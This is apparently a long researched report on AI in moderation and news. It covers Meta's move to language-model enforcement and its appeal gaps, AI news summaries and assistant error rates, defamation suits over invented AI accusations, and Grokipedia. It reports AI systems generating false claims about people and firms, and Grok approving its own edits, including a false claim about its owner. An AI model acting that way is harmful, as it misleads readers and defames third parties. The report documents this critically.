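Meta introduced language models into content moderation gradually. In 2025 it used them to remove posts from the moderators' queue when it was sure the posts did not break its rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. By May of that year, Meta said the models had begun to outperform humans in some policy areas, as WYSU (2025) reported. Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors.

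| Step | Before | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Older software and users' reports | Language models too, in languages spoken by 98% of people online; users can still report posts |
| First decision | Software or a moderator, often at an outside firm | A language model for a growing share of posts |
| Explanation | A notice from Meta | A notice, and an AI assistant meant to make the reasons and appeal options easier to see |
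| Appeal | The user can appeal | The user can still appeal |
| Last resort | Oversight Board; in the EU, also an independent dispute body | The same |

Meta says it will switch a task to what it calls AI-first enforcement only after the model has consistently outperformed the existing system in all its tests, which include comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. People will still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the decisions with the highest stakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives reports to the police and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts as examples of such decisions. It doesn't mention appeals over single posts, the kind most users would make. But in the EU, the DSA forbids platforms to decide these appeals solely by machine.

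For the passenger, the change may mean that no one reads her post before Meta removes it. In one respect, it also makes it easier to tell who decided. When a contractor's employee removed a post under Meta's rules, the employee, the contractor and Meta could each say that another was responsible, but Meta has no one else to name when its own model removes the post.

### Meta's reasons and results

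Meta justifies the change mostly with test results. One system found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. Another cut user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80 per cent. A third caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, so people who post in other languages may gain the most.

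In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on Meta's progress in replacing human moderators with language models. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says that the models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90 per cent for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the target above 90 per cent. The plan covers advertisements as well as posts, according to Social Media Today (2026).

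Meta told the newspaper that the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and found 10 per cent more violations. The first figure is relative, so if reviewers got 100 out of every 1,000 posts wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. That improvement is worthwhile, but much smaller than the results Meta chose for its announcement.

The *Financial Times*'s sources gave a different reason for the hurry, saying the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies this. A cheaper system can also be a better one, so both explanations could be true, but they would lead to different decisions about how many people to keep for appeals. Some employees said the rollout was too fast. They described models that blocked harmless posts or made them invisible, and said Meta lacked adequate measures of how well the models performed. Meta rejects this too.

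heise also reports that Meta trained the models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in appeals, and that it told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. If people decide fewer appeals in future, Meta will have fewer fresh human judgements to train on and to check the models against.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the most recent official figures, which show that about 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct from January to June. In the third quarter of 2025, the figures were more than 90 and more than 87 per cent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Accuracy has therefore improved noticeably on Instagram and barely changed on Facebook. Meta also credits language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity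 from about 0.10 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. The figures stop in June, so they don't show whether Meta reached its target for the end of the year.

They also do not establish that language models caused Instagram's improvement. Meta had been trying to remove less content since January 2025, when it admitted that automated scanning for every kind of violation had taken down too much. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. That explains a fall in the number of mistakes, but the percentage of correct removals would rise only if something else changed too, such as Meta leaving borderline posts up.

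Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that AI would also help to estimate how much violating content people see, starting with the following reports. There may be good reasons for this, since human labels vary too. In the same reports, Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how it trained its reviewers. But if similar models remove content and measure how much is left, they may misread the same posts, and those mistakes would not be counted as errors. The reports also mention a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period, but they don't give the number of posts affected.

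### YouTube without its reviewers, spring 2020

YouTube had made a similar change much faster in March 2020, when it sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove videos that people would normally have checked. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reported that the company removed more videos in the second quarter, the first full quarter under this arrangement, than in any earlier quarter.

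| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | about 25% | about 50% |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020) and the others from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*; the percentages are calculated from these figures. People appealed at almost the same rate as before, but their appeals succeeded about twice as often. The last row is approximate because some reinstatements come from appeals made in a different quarter, but a doubling is hard to explain by timing alone.

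YouTube had expected this. It said it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and it chose too much, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Removals tripled in the areas it considered most sensitive, violent extremism and child safety. The removals did less harm than it might seem, since 42 per cent of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). In September YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said the company was bringing more human reviewers back.

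The software of 2020 was much cruder than today's language models, and YouTube deliberately set it to remove too much, so we can learn little about Meta from its error rates. The episode is still a rather good example of accountability. An identifiable company announced which kind of mistake it preferred, published figures showing the resulting errors, and changed its approach within months. It could do so because it still had reviewers to call back. Meta will find it harder to bring back its outside reviewers once their contracts have lapsed.

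### How many mistakes nobody examines

Meta reports that it mistakenly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people posted in the third quarter of 2025, and that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Both figures describe the same errors. According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million of them on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total.

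An imaginary platform of roughly this size helps to work out how many such mistakes a person would ever look at. It rests on these assumptions:

- The platform removes 5 million posts a day, and 10 per cent of the removals are wrong.
- Of the people whose posts it removes, 3 per cent appeal, about as many as on YouTube in 2020. They are equally likely to appeal whether or not the removal was wrong.
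- One person reads 200 appeals in an eight-hour shift and always judges correctly.
- There are 250 such people at work each day. They read appeals picked at random, and software closes the rest.

The platform then makes 500,000 wrongful removals a day and receives 150,000 appeals. The staff read 50,000 appeals, of which 5,000 concern wrongful removals. The other 495,000 wrongful removals get no human review after removal. In the other rows, the error rate or the number of removals changes and the staff stays the same.

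| Error rate | Removals a day | Wrongful removals | Found by a person on appeal | Never examined on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 million | 500,000 | 5,000 | 495,000 |
| 8.7% (13% fewer errors) | 5 million | 435,000 | 4,350 | 430,650 |
| 5% | 5 million | 250,000 | 2,500 | 247,500 |
| 8.7% | 6 million | 522,000 | 4,350 | 517,650 |

An improvement as large as the one Meta claims spares 65,000 people a day but still leaves more than 430,000 mistakes that nobody examines. In the last row, the system makes fewer errors per removal but removes a fifth more posts, so it wrongs more people than at the start.

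The assumption about who appeals is probably too pessimistic, because people with a good case should be more likely to appeal. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed under the DSA. If 30 per cent of appeals on the imaginary platform were justified, the same staff would find 15,000 wrongful removals a day in the first row instead of 5,000. Tripling the staff to 750, enough to read every appeal, would raise that to 45,000. Hiring more readers would not help the other 455,000 people, who never appealed and who might well include our passenger if her protest is tomorrow morning.

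Independent bodies overturn a high share of the platform decisions they review, but few decisions reach them. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies in the EU reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about ten a day, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

This is not an argument for going back to human moderators. If people had made all the first decisions and got 10 per cent wrong, appeals would have found the same tiny fraction of their mistakes. Somebody would at least have read each post, but a moderator who has read hundreds since is unlikely to remember why she removed a particular one.

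Appeals are a poor way to measure how often a system goes wrong, and a random sample is much better. Fifty people could check 10,000 randomly chosen removals a day, which would give the overall error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But a sample doesn't restore the posts outside it, and it can miss problems that affect small groups. If a language accounts for one removal in 1,000, the daily sample would include only about ten posts in it. The model could then make twice as many mistakes in that language for a week or more before anyone could be confident of it, which is a long time in a fast-moving conflict.

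### What the Oversight Board accepts and asks for

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs replied within days of Meta's announcement in March. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues accept that the plan could bring large benefits if it works as Meta says. They expect fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, better moderation in languages that Meta has served badly, and enforcement on a scale that human reviewers cannot reach. It would also spare those reviewers some of the worst material on the internet. The Board had pressed Meta on such matters for years, so the acknowledgment is sincere.

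Its worries are partly technical. AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, can be biased or invent things, and may not keep up with a sudden crisis. The co-chairs also dislike the idea of language models in effect deciding what people may say without human rights necessarily being central to those decisions.

The co-chairs ask Meta to collect and assess more data during the change and to publish the results of its tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. These results should show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Companies should explain how they align their models with human rights standards and use regular audits of real decisions to retrain the models, with people taking part. The co-chairs also want continuous, independent oversight of how the systems decide, which they say is necessary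 whether people or machines moderate. The Board offers to do some of this work.

Most of these requests concern the policy rather than individual removals, and the calculation suggests that effort should go into the policy. The request for results by culture and conflict zone matters most, since a worldwide average of 91 per cent could hide a much lower figure somewhere. In its announcement, Meta promises to work with the Board and other outside experts, but it describes only its own tests.

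In July the Oversight Board reported that popular language models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). Writing criticism and moderating it are different tasks, so the result doesn't show that such models would also remove more criticism of repressive regimes, but it is a good reason to test whether they would.

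Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) ("Fake AI videos") describes two cases the Board decided in September about AI-made videos that Meta had left up. One showed a Scottish politician making invented remarks about refugees. The other was a doctored television interview with a Muslim activist who had been talking about menstrual health education. Meta's system automatically closed a report about the second video, and then an appeal. The Board ordered Meta to remove both videos and recommended that it use signs of AI manipulation when deciding which reports to handle first. The account doesn't suggest that a language model closed the appeal, and simpler software could have done it. But the case shows that a right to appeal doesn't guarantee that a person will read the appeal.

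The Board can reverse a decision that reaches it, but it can only recommend changes to the system's design. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to implementing 80 per cent of them or exploring whether it could, so that figure includes some it may not implement. The Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). It is doubtful whether the Board could oversee millions of machine decisions. One commentator quoted by The Living Library thinks AI-driven moderation would require either a larger board or much stronger support for it, including research staff and faster procedures.

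### What the EU's public database can reveal

Some of the data the Board wants might seem to exist already. The DSA requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a post, and to send a copy without personal data to a public database, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In 2026 its front page showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months and listed 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated.

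That percentage is weak evidence about social media. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that groups the same data by platform, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, and those decisions don't affect anyone's political speech.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers only the eight largest social media platforms. It compares all 630 million statements they sent for the second half of 2025 with their own summary reports.

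| Platform | How its database entries describe decisions | What conflicts with this |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Their own reports describe extensive automation |
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Little; its own report is fairly similar |
| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | Its own report gives a very high share of fully automated decisions |
| X | Nearly all made without automation | X made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared |

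So we cannot use the database to find out how many of Meta's removals were made without human involvement, which is the figure that matters most here. Facebook's entries roughly match its reports. The database lists 184 million removals and other restrictions that Facebook made on its own initiative under its own rules, and its report lists 172 million. YouTube, by contrast, reported 30 million such actions, excluding advertisements, but filed fewer than 200,000 statements about them.

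Facebook reported a recall of 52 per cent for its automated systems, which means that they caught about half of the violations they should have caught. This figure appears in the summary reports but not in the database. It predates the March announcement and supports Meta's view that the older systems needed replacing.

Individual entries are even less informative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they don't include the moderated post, or the user's options for redress, because those concern only the user. Entries stay searchable on the site for six months, and the daily files go into storage after 18 months. An entry has 35 fields, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research which found that most submissions mention only a breach of the platform's terms.

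Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested the format against ten questions that a useful record of a decision should answer. The format fully covers four, partly covers two and doesn't cover the other four, including whether an outsider could reconstruct the decision from the record. Brandes then examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the first grading, which Brandes checked, but any reader of the database can confirm the gap by opening a few entries.

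The database can show that a platform suddenly removes twice as much as before, or that it files its statements a month late, as X typically did. But it doesn't include the posts themselves, which researchers would need to judge whether a removal was right. The entry for the passenger's post might record that Facebook removed something for breaking its terms, but readers couldn't tell that the post was about a bus depot. Researchers can request the posts under a separate part of the DSA.

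## AI summaries and answers that rewrite the news

Unlike X's ranking and Meta's removals, AI summaries change the wording of what people read. A phone condenses several news alerts into one line, a search engine puts its own paragraph above the links, and a chatbot answers a question about the news in sentences no journalist wrote. The company behind the summary makes an editorial decision about other people's reporting, and the newspaper that did the reporting usually doesn't know what the reader saw.

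### Four steps from article to answer

When a passenger asks a chatbot whether her bus depot is closing, software retrieves articles that seem to match her question and selects passages from them. A language model summarizes the passages in a short answer, and the app presents it, usually with links. Each step can introduce its own kind of error.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
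|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The software finds this week's report on the council's plan | It finds last year's report about another depot |
| Select | It picks the paragraph about the council's vote next month | It picks a line from a satirical column |
| Compress | "The council plans to close the depot" | "The council has closed the depot" |
| Present | The answer credits the local paper and links to its report | It credits a paper that never reported this, or nobody |

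The model can also add something that isn't in any of the articles, because it learned in training what such stories usually contain. People call this hallucination. Attribution tends to get lost in the last two steps. Once the model has merged three articles into one sentence, readers can't tell from a single link after it which article supports which part.

Restricting the system to reliable articles removes only some of these errors. ChatEurope, a joint project of European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers only from its partners' journalism. ChatEurope (2026) reported in December on the chatbot's first 16 months, in which users sent almost 89,700 messages. The team found it harder to make the answers accurate than to get the articles into the system, since the model had to rely on the articles and not on its general knowledge. They first chose the fastest model available,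 but its answers left out details, so they switched to a slower, more capable one. Vague questions still tend to bring up articles from the wrong period.

### Apple's alerts under the BBC's name

In autumn 2024 Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that included summaries of app notifications. That December it produced an alert under the BBC's name falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* reports that the BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

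The programmer Simon Willison pointed to a similar mistake in a summary of a *New York Times* headline. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the feature shortened this to "Netanyahu arrested". As Willison (2024) understood it, a small language model on the phone wrote the summaries, and no person reviewed them.

This left the BBC's editors with nothing to correct, because their own alert was accurate. If they sent a second alert to clarify, the phone might summarise that too. Only Apple could change the feature or switch it off. The week after the false alert, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature, as Cult of Mac's *Apple faces pressure to drop AI news summaries after false headline* reported. Apple left it running, and more false alerts followed. One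 named Luke Littler the winner of the world darts final before he had played it, and another said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

In mid-January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint, Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps and promised to bring back an improved version, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. The summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now have to turn them on, and a notice warns that summarising may change the meaning of a headline.

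Few organisations are better placed than the BBC to complain to a technology company, yet it took a month to get Apple to act. The BBC had no formal power over Apple, so it had to rely on publicity. A regional paper with the same complaint would have attracted much less. The false alert also carried the BBC's name, and readers who believed it had no reason to blame Apple.

### Google's headlines and overviews

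Google has also tested AI-written headlines in Discover, the feed of suggested articles in its phone app, where they replace the publisher's own. If the model drops a qualification, the rest of the headline is too short to supply it. A publisher that corrects its own headline doesn't automatically correct Google's.

AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, reach people who were only looking for links. Google is fairly cautious about using them for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google switches them off for some news searches, especially about breaking stories, and shows a row of publishers' articles instead. This is a sensible editorial policy, since early reports are often wrong and the model has little to check them against.

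A test from August 2026 suggests the quality of such summaries varies a lot between products. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page of results offered only false information.

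AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The test used only 30 questions, all in English and about state propaganda, so it is weak evidence about everyday news. But unlike most tests of AI answers, it compared AI with what people would otherwise have used, and the chatbots did better. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington, who has tested such tools extensively, told NPR that a chatbot had found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

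NPR also told the companies about the errors it had found. By the time its report appeared, Bing no longer produced an AI summary for the failed questions NPR had shared with Microsoft, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. So the companies can act quickly on errors when a national broadcaster is about to report them.

Publishers have little say in how AI summaries use their work. Penske Media, which owns *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, sued Google, arguing that it could not keep its articles out of AI Overviews and still appear normally in search results. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the suit in September 2026. Press Gazette's *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* reports that he expressed sympathy for the publishers but found they had no antitrust claim because Google had never promised them traffic in return for their content.

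### How often assistants get the news wrong

The best-known error rates come from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study.

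The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 31 per cent had serious problems with sources, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Including minor problems, 81 per cent of the answers had at least one, according to ASIS International.

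The 20 per cent is the closest figure to the share of answers that were false, and it is still high. People often quote the 45 per cent that way, but it covers significant problems of any kind. Gemini accounts for much of the rest, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers and serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent. The other three assistants stayed below 25 per cent on sourcing. If all four contributed equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent for significant problems of any kind and 17 per cent for sourcing.

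The assistants were already improving. In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, 51 per cent of answers to the BBC's questions had significant problems, compared with 37 per cent in the later study. The broadcasters are not neutral judges, since they compete with the assistants for readers and the EBU has used the results to press for stricter enforcement of EU law. But other people can check whether an attribution is missing or a fact is outdated.

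After the study, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although the assistants had changed a great deal by then. NPR's test is newer but measures something else, so we can't use it to tell whether the 45 per cent figure has fallen.

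### Who uses the answers and who checks them

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford found in *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) that 10 per cent of the people it surveyed used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7 per cent the year before. Only 1 per cent called it their main source of news. Weekly use was 17 per cent in the youngest group and 5 per cent in the oldest. It also differed widely between countries, at 14 per cent in South Korea and 4 per cent in the UK, the lowest of any country surveyed.

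The British regulator Ofcom got a much higher figure. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* reports that 21 per cent of UK adults in Ofcom's survey had used AI for news. But Ofcom asked about AI in general over a month, while the Institute asked about chatbots over a week. Neither figure includes everyone who read an AI summary while searching for something else.

In 27 countries, 4 per cent of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original article, against 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because it is a share of all respondents, and only 9 per cent of them used chatbots for news. Among those who did, a little over four in ten (42 per cent, according to GIJN) said they clicked through always or often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of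 platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure for ChatGPT, with one in four users saying they click through to links.

These figures are self-reported, and opening the source sounds responsible, so the true rates may well be lower. Even if the reported rates are accurate, more than half of the people who get news from chatbots don't regularly open the source. Those who do open it are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source.

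Visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 per cent in the United States, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. AI Overviews are a plausible cause, but the figures don't separate their effect from everything else that changed that year.

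### Defamation suits in the United States

If an AI answer falsely accuses a person or company, they can sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. Section 230 usually shields companies from liability for what other people post online, but Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect them from liability for text their own AI systems generate. The cases have therefore depended on older questions, such as whether a reader would have believed the statement and what the company knew.

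In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the first of these cases to produce a judgment on the evidence. The radio host Mark Walters had sued in June 2023 over a ChatGPT answer suggesting that he had embezzled money from a gun rights group (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). The court found that a reasonable reader in the user's position could not have believed the answer, that OpenAI had shown its warnings, and that Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the answer would probably be false.

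Wolf River Electric, a solar power contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had never been such a lawsuit. The company sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land counts at least six suits of this kind in the United States in two years, including Wolf River's.

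An AI Overview had accused Wolf River of misleading customers about costs and pressing them into contracts with hidden fees. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, none of the four sources cited in the overview mentioned a lawsuit against Wolf River, and one didn't mention the company at all. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Public figures have to prove much more, but Wolf River doesn't appear to be one.

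Google tried to move the case from state court to federal court, where large companies generally prefer to defend themselves. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Ten months after Wolf River sued, the only question resolved was which court would hear the case.

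The conservative activist Robby Starbuck first complained to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot, Bard, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee tried to help him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had failed and had resigned. Starbuck's lawsuit, filed in October 2025, lists 22 later statements by Google's AI products, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record he doesn't have. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) describes a similar suit against Meta, filed six months earlier, as settled.

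Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone they had misled, according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). It also relied on the warnings it shows users. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. Her ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) decides only that Starbuck may gather evidence. At this stage, a Delaware court must accept his allegations as true and ask whether he could possibly win.

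Starbuck says that Google's AI generated statements that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him and had been designed to harm Google's political opponents. Google objected that he could not reasonably call the system's output habitually false and then rely on these statements. In the opinion, Adams called the theory of a deliberate design sensational but would not rule it out before anyone had examined the evidence. A chatbot's output is very weak evidence of its maker's records and motives, and Starbuck will need better evidence at trial.

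Starbuck will also have to prove what American law calls actual malice, because both sides treat him as a public figure. He must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind. A court can examine what a newspaper's reporter and editor knew, but Matthias's gap applies to Google's AI answers because nobody at the company wrote or read the sentences about Starbuck before they appeared.

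A complaint can narrow that gap, because anyone at the company who reads it then knows about the problem. Starbuck sent Google's lawyers letters in July and August 2025, before all 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters but thought they might have described the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted. But a language model can invent a new accusation each time, so someone who has read a letter about a fictitious conviction doesn't obviously know that next week's answer will mention a fictitious ex-wife.

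### The Munich injunction

In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about a Google AI Overview because the overview was not false when read in full, but the court accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court went further and issued an injunction against Google, PPC Land reports.

Two Munich publishers found that searching for one of their names with the German word for "fraud scheme" produced an AI overview accusing that publisher of luring customers into subscription traps and demanding money for services they had never ordered. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to searches for the companies, according to UTS (2026), so even readers with no suspicions could reach the overview.

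The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied from its complaints address the same day, saying that it could not process the complaint and referring them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The injunction came nearly four months after the first letter.

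Google argued that it had only gathered other people's information. It wanted the court to treat it as a host of third-party content under the DSA, or at least as a search engine, which has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court rejected both comparisons. The overview had combined and organised material in a way that no source had, and some of its claims, such as links between the publishers and other companies, did not appear on any of the pages it cited. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced them. In any case, the publishers had notified Google twice, and it had not stopped.

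The court also considered what would happen if Google won. The publishers couldn't sue the cited websites for a claim those websites had never made. If Google were not responsible either, nobody would be, and the publishers would have no effective remedy. Tigard would say that this alone doesn't make Google a fitting target for blame. The judges had the easier task of deciding who must stop the false statement, and Google's control of the system is enough to settle that.

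Google must pay 80 per cent of the costs and risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. But this is a preliminary ruling by a regional court, and Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

### Labels, links and the reader's choice

In all these disputes, the companies say they adequately warned readers. Google told the Munich court that its overviews carry an AI label and links to their sources, and that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. Microsoft told NPR that it tells users when they are dealing with AI and encourages them to check the sources. Google complained that NPR had counted some answers as failures even though they gave useful context and links.

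This defence has some merit. Someone who sees a warning and then keeps questioning a chatbot until it says something outrageous has not been misled, and Google says this is how Starbuck got his answers. The Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings after hearing evidence about what the user had seen. Adams had no such evidence about Google's warnings, so she left the question open. If companies had to guarantee the accuracy of every sentence about every person, they might well refuse to answer questions about people, and NPR's results suggest that some readers would be worse off with ordinary search.

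The Munich court rejected this argument. It reasoned that many people read only the headline, and that a newspaper can't excuse a false headline by printing the qualification further down. An AI Overview likewise reads as a complete answer, and this one gave readers no reason to doubt it. The survey figures support the court, since even by their own account most chatbot users don't regularly open the sources. Links help even less when the model has invented a claim. To discover that the accusation against Wolf River was false, a customer would have had to read all four sources and notice that none contained it.

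Readers also have varying degrees of choice. People decide to open a chatbot, and iPhone users now decide whether to have their news alerts summarised. DuckDuckGo lets users turn its summaries off. Google doesn't, which weakens its argument from user choice.

The people described in a summary get no choice. In March 2025, a customer with a $150,000 contract asked Wolf River about a lawsuit they had read about on Google. The chief executive explained that the lawsuit didn't exist, a clearer warning than any label, but the customer cancelled anyway, according to the complaint.

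## Grokipedia and Community Notes

An encyclopedia article stays online to be cited and copied, whereas a search engine's AI summary may change by the next day. Elon Musk's companies run two systems that use AI to write lasting text about public matters, and the two give people very different roles. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia in which Grok writes the articles and decides which corrections to accept. Community Notes is a programme on X that attaches short corrections to misleading posts. AI programs can write these notes, but volunteers rate them, and a note appears under the post only if its ratings are good enough.

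### How Grokipedia writes and changes articles

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Musk said on a podcast that he had asked for Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the public internet, fix mistakes, add context and delete whatever was wrong. Each article carries the caption "fact-checked by Grok" and the time since that check.

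Readers cannot edit Grokipedia's articles, but they can propose changes. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes how the process is meant to work.

1. A reader highlights a passage and submits a suggestion through a form.
2. The suggestion appears as "in review" in a public log attached to the article.
3. Grok approves or rejects it. In the first months the median decision took about three minutes.
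4. If Grok approves the change, it goes into the article and the log lists it as "implemented".

Grok also reviews edits that it has suggested itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found that Grok had come to submit more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70 per cent of those from people. Some of its refusals look like sound editing. For example, it turned down its own proposal to mention that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused a television interview, because it considered this a minor personal conflict. But on 31 January 2026 it proposed adding to Musk's article that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. Files released the day before mentioned him several times.

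A second look by the same model is a weaker check than a second editor, since the model may repeat its own mistake. Grok can give a written reason for a decision, which users of X's feed don't get, but Grok faces no consequences if the reason is bad. The people who could be held accountable are at the company. As of February 2026, they had published nothing about which models Grokipedia used or what guidelines it applied to corrections, according to Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* ("Musk declares war on Wikipedia and launches AI-based rival").

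### What independent studies found

Much of Grokipedia came straight from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared articles at launch with their Wikipedia counterparts. Of the Grokipedia articles it collected, 56 per cent carried over Wikipedia's licence, and these were on average 90 per cent similar to the originals, compared with 77 per cent for the rest. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited twice as many sources. They included 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars. These were a tiny share of the total, but English Wikipedia cited neither site.

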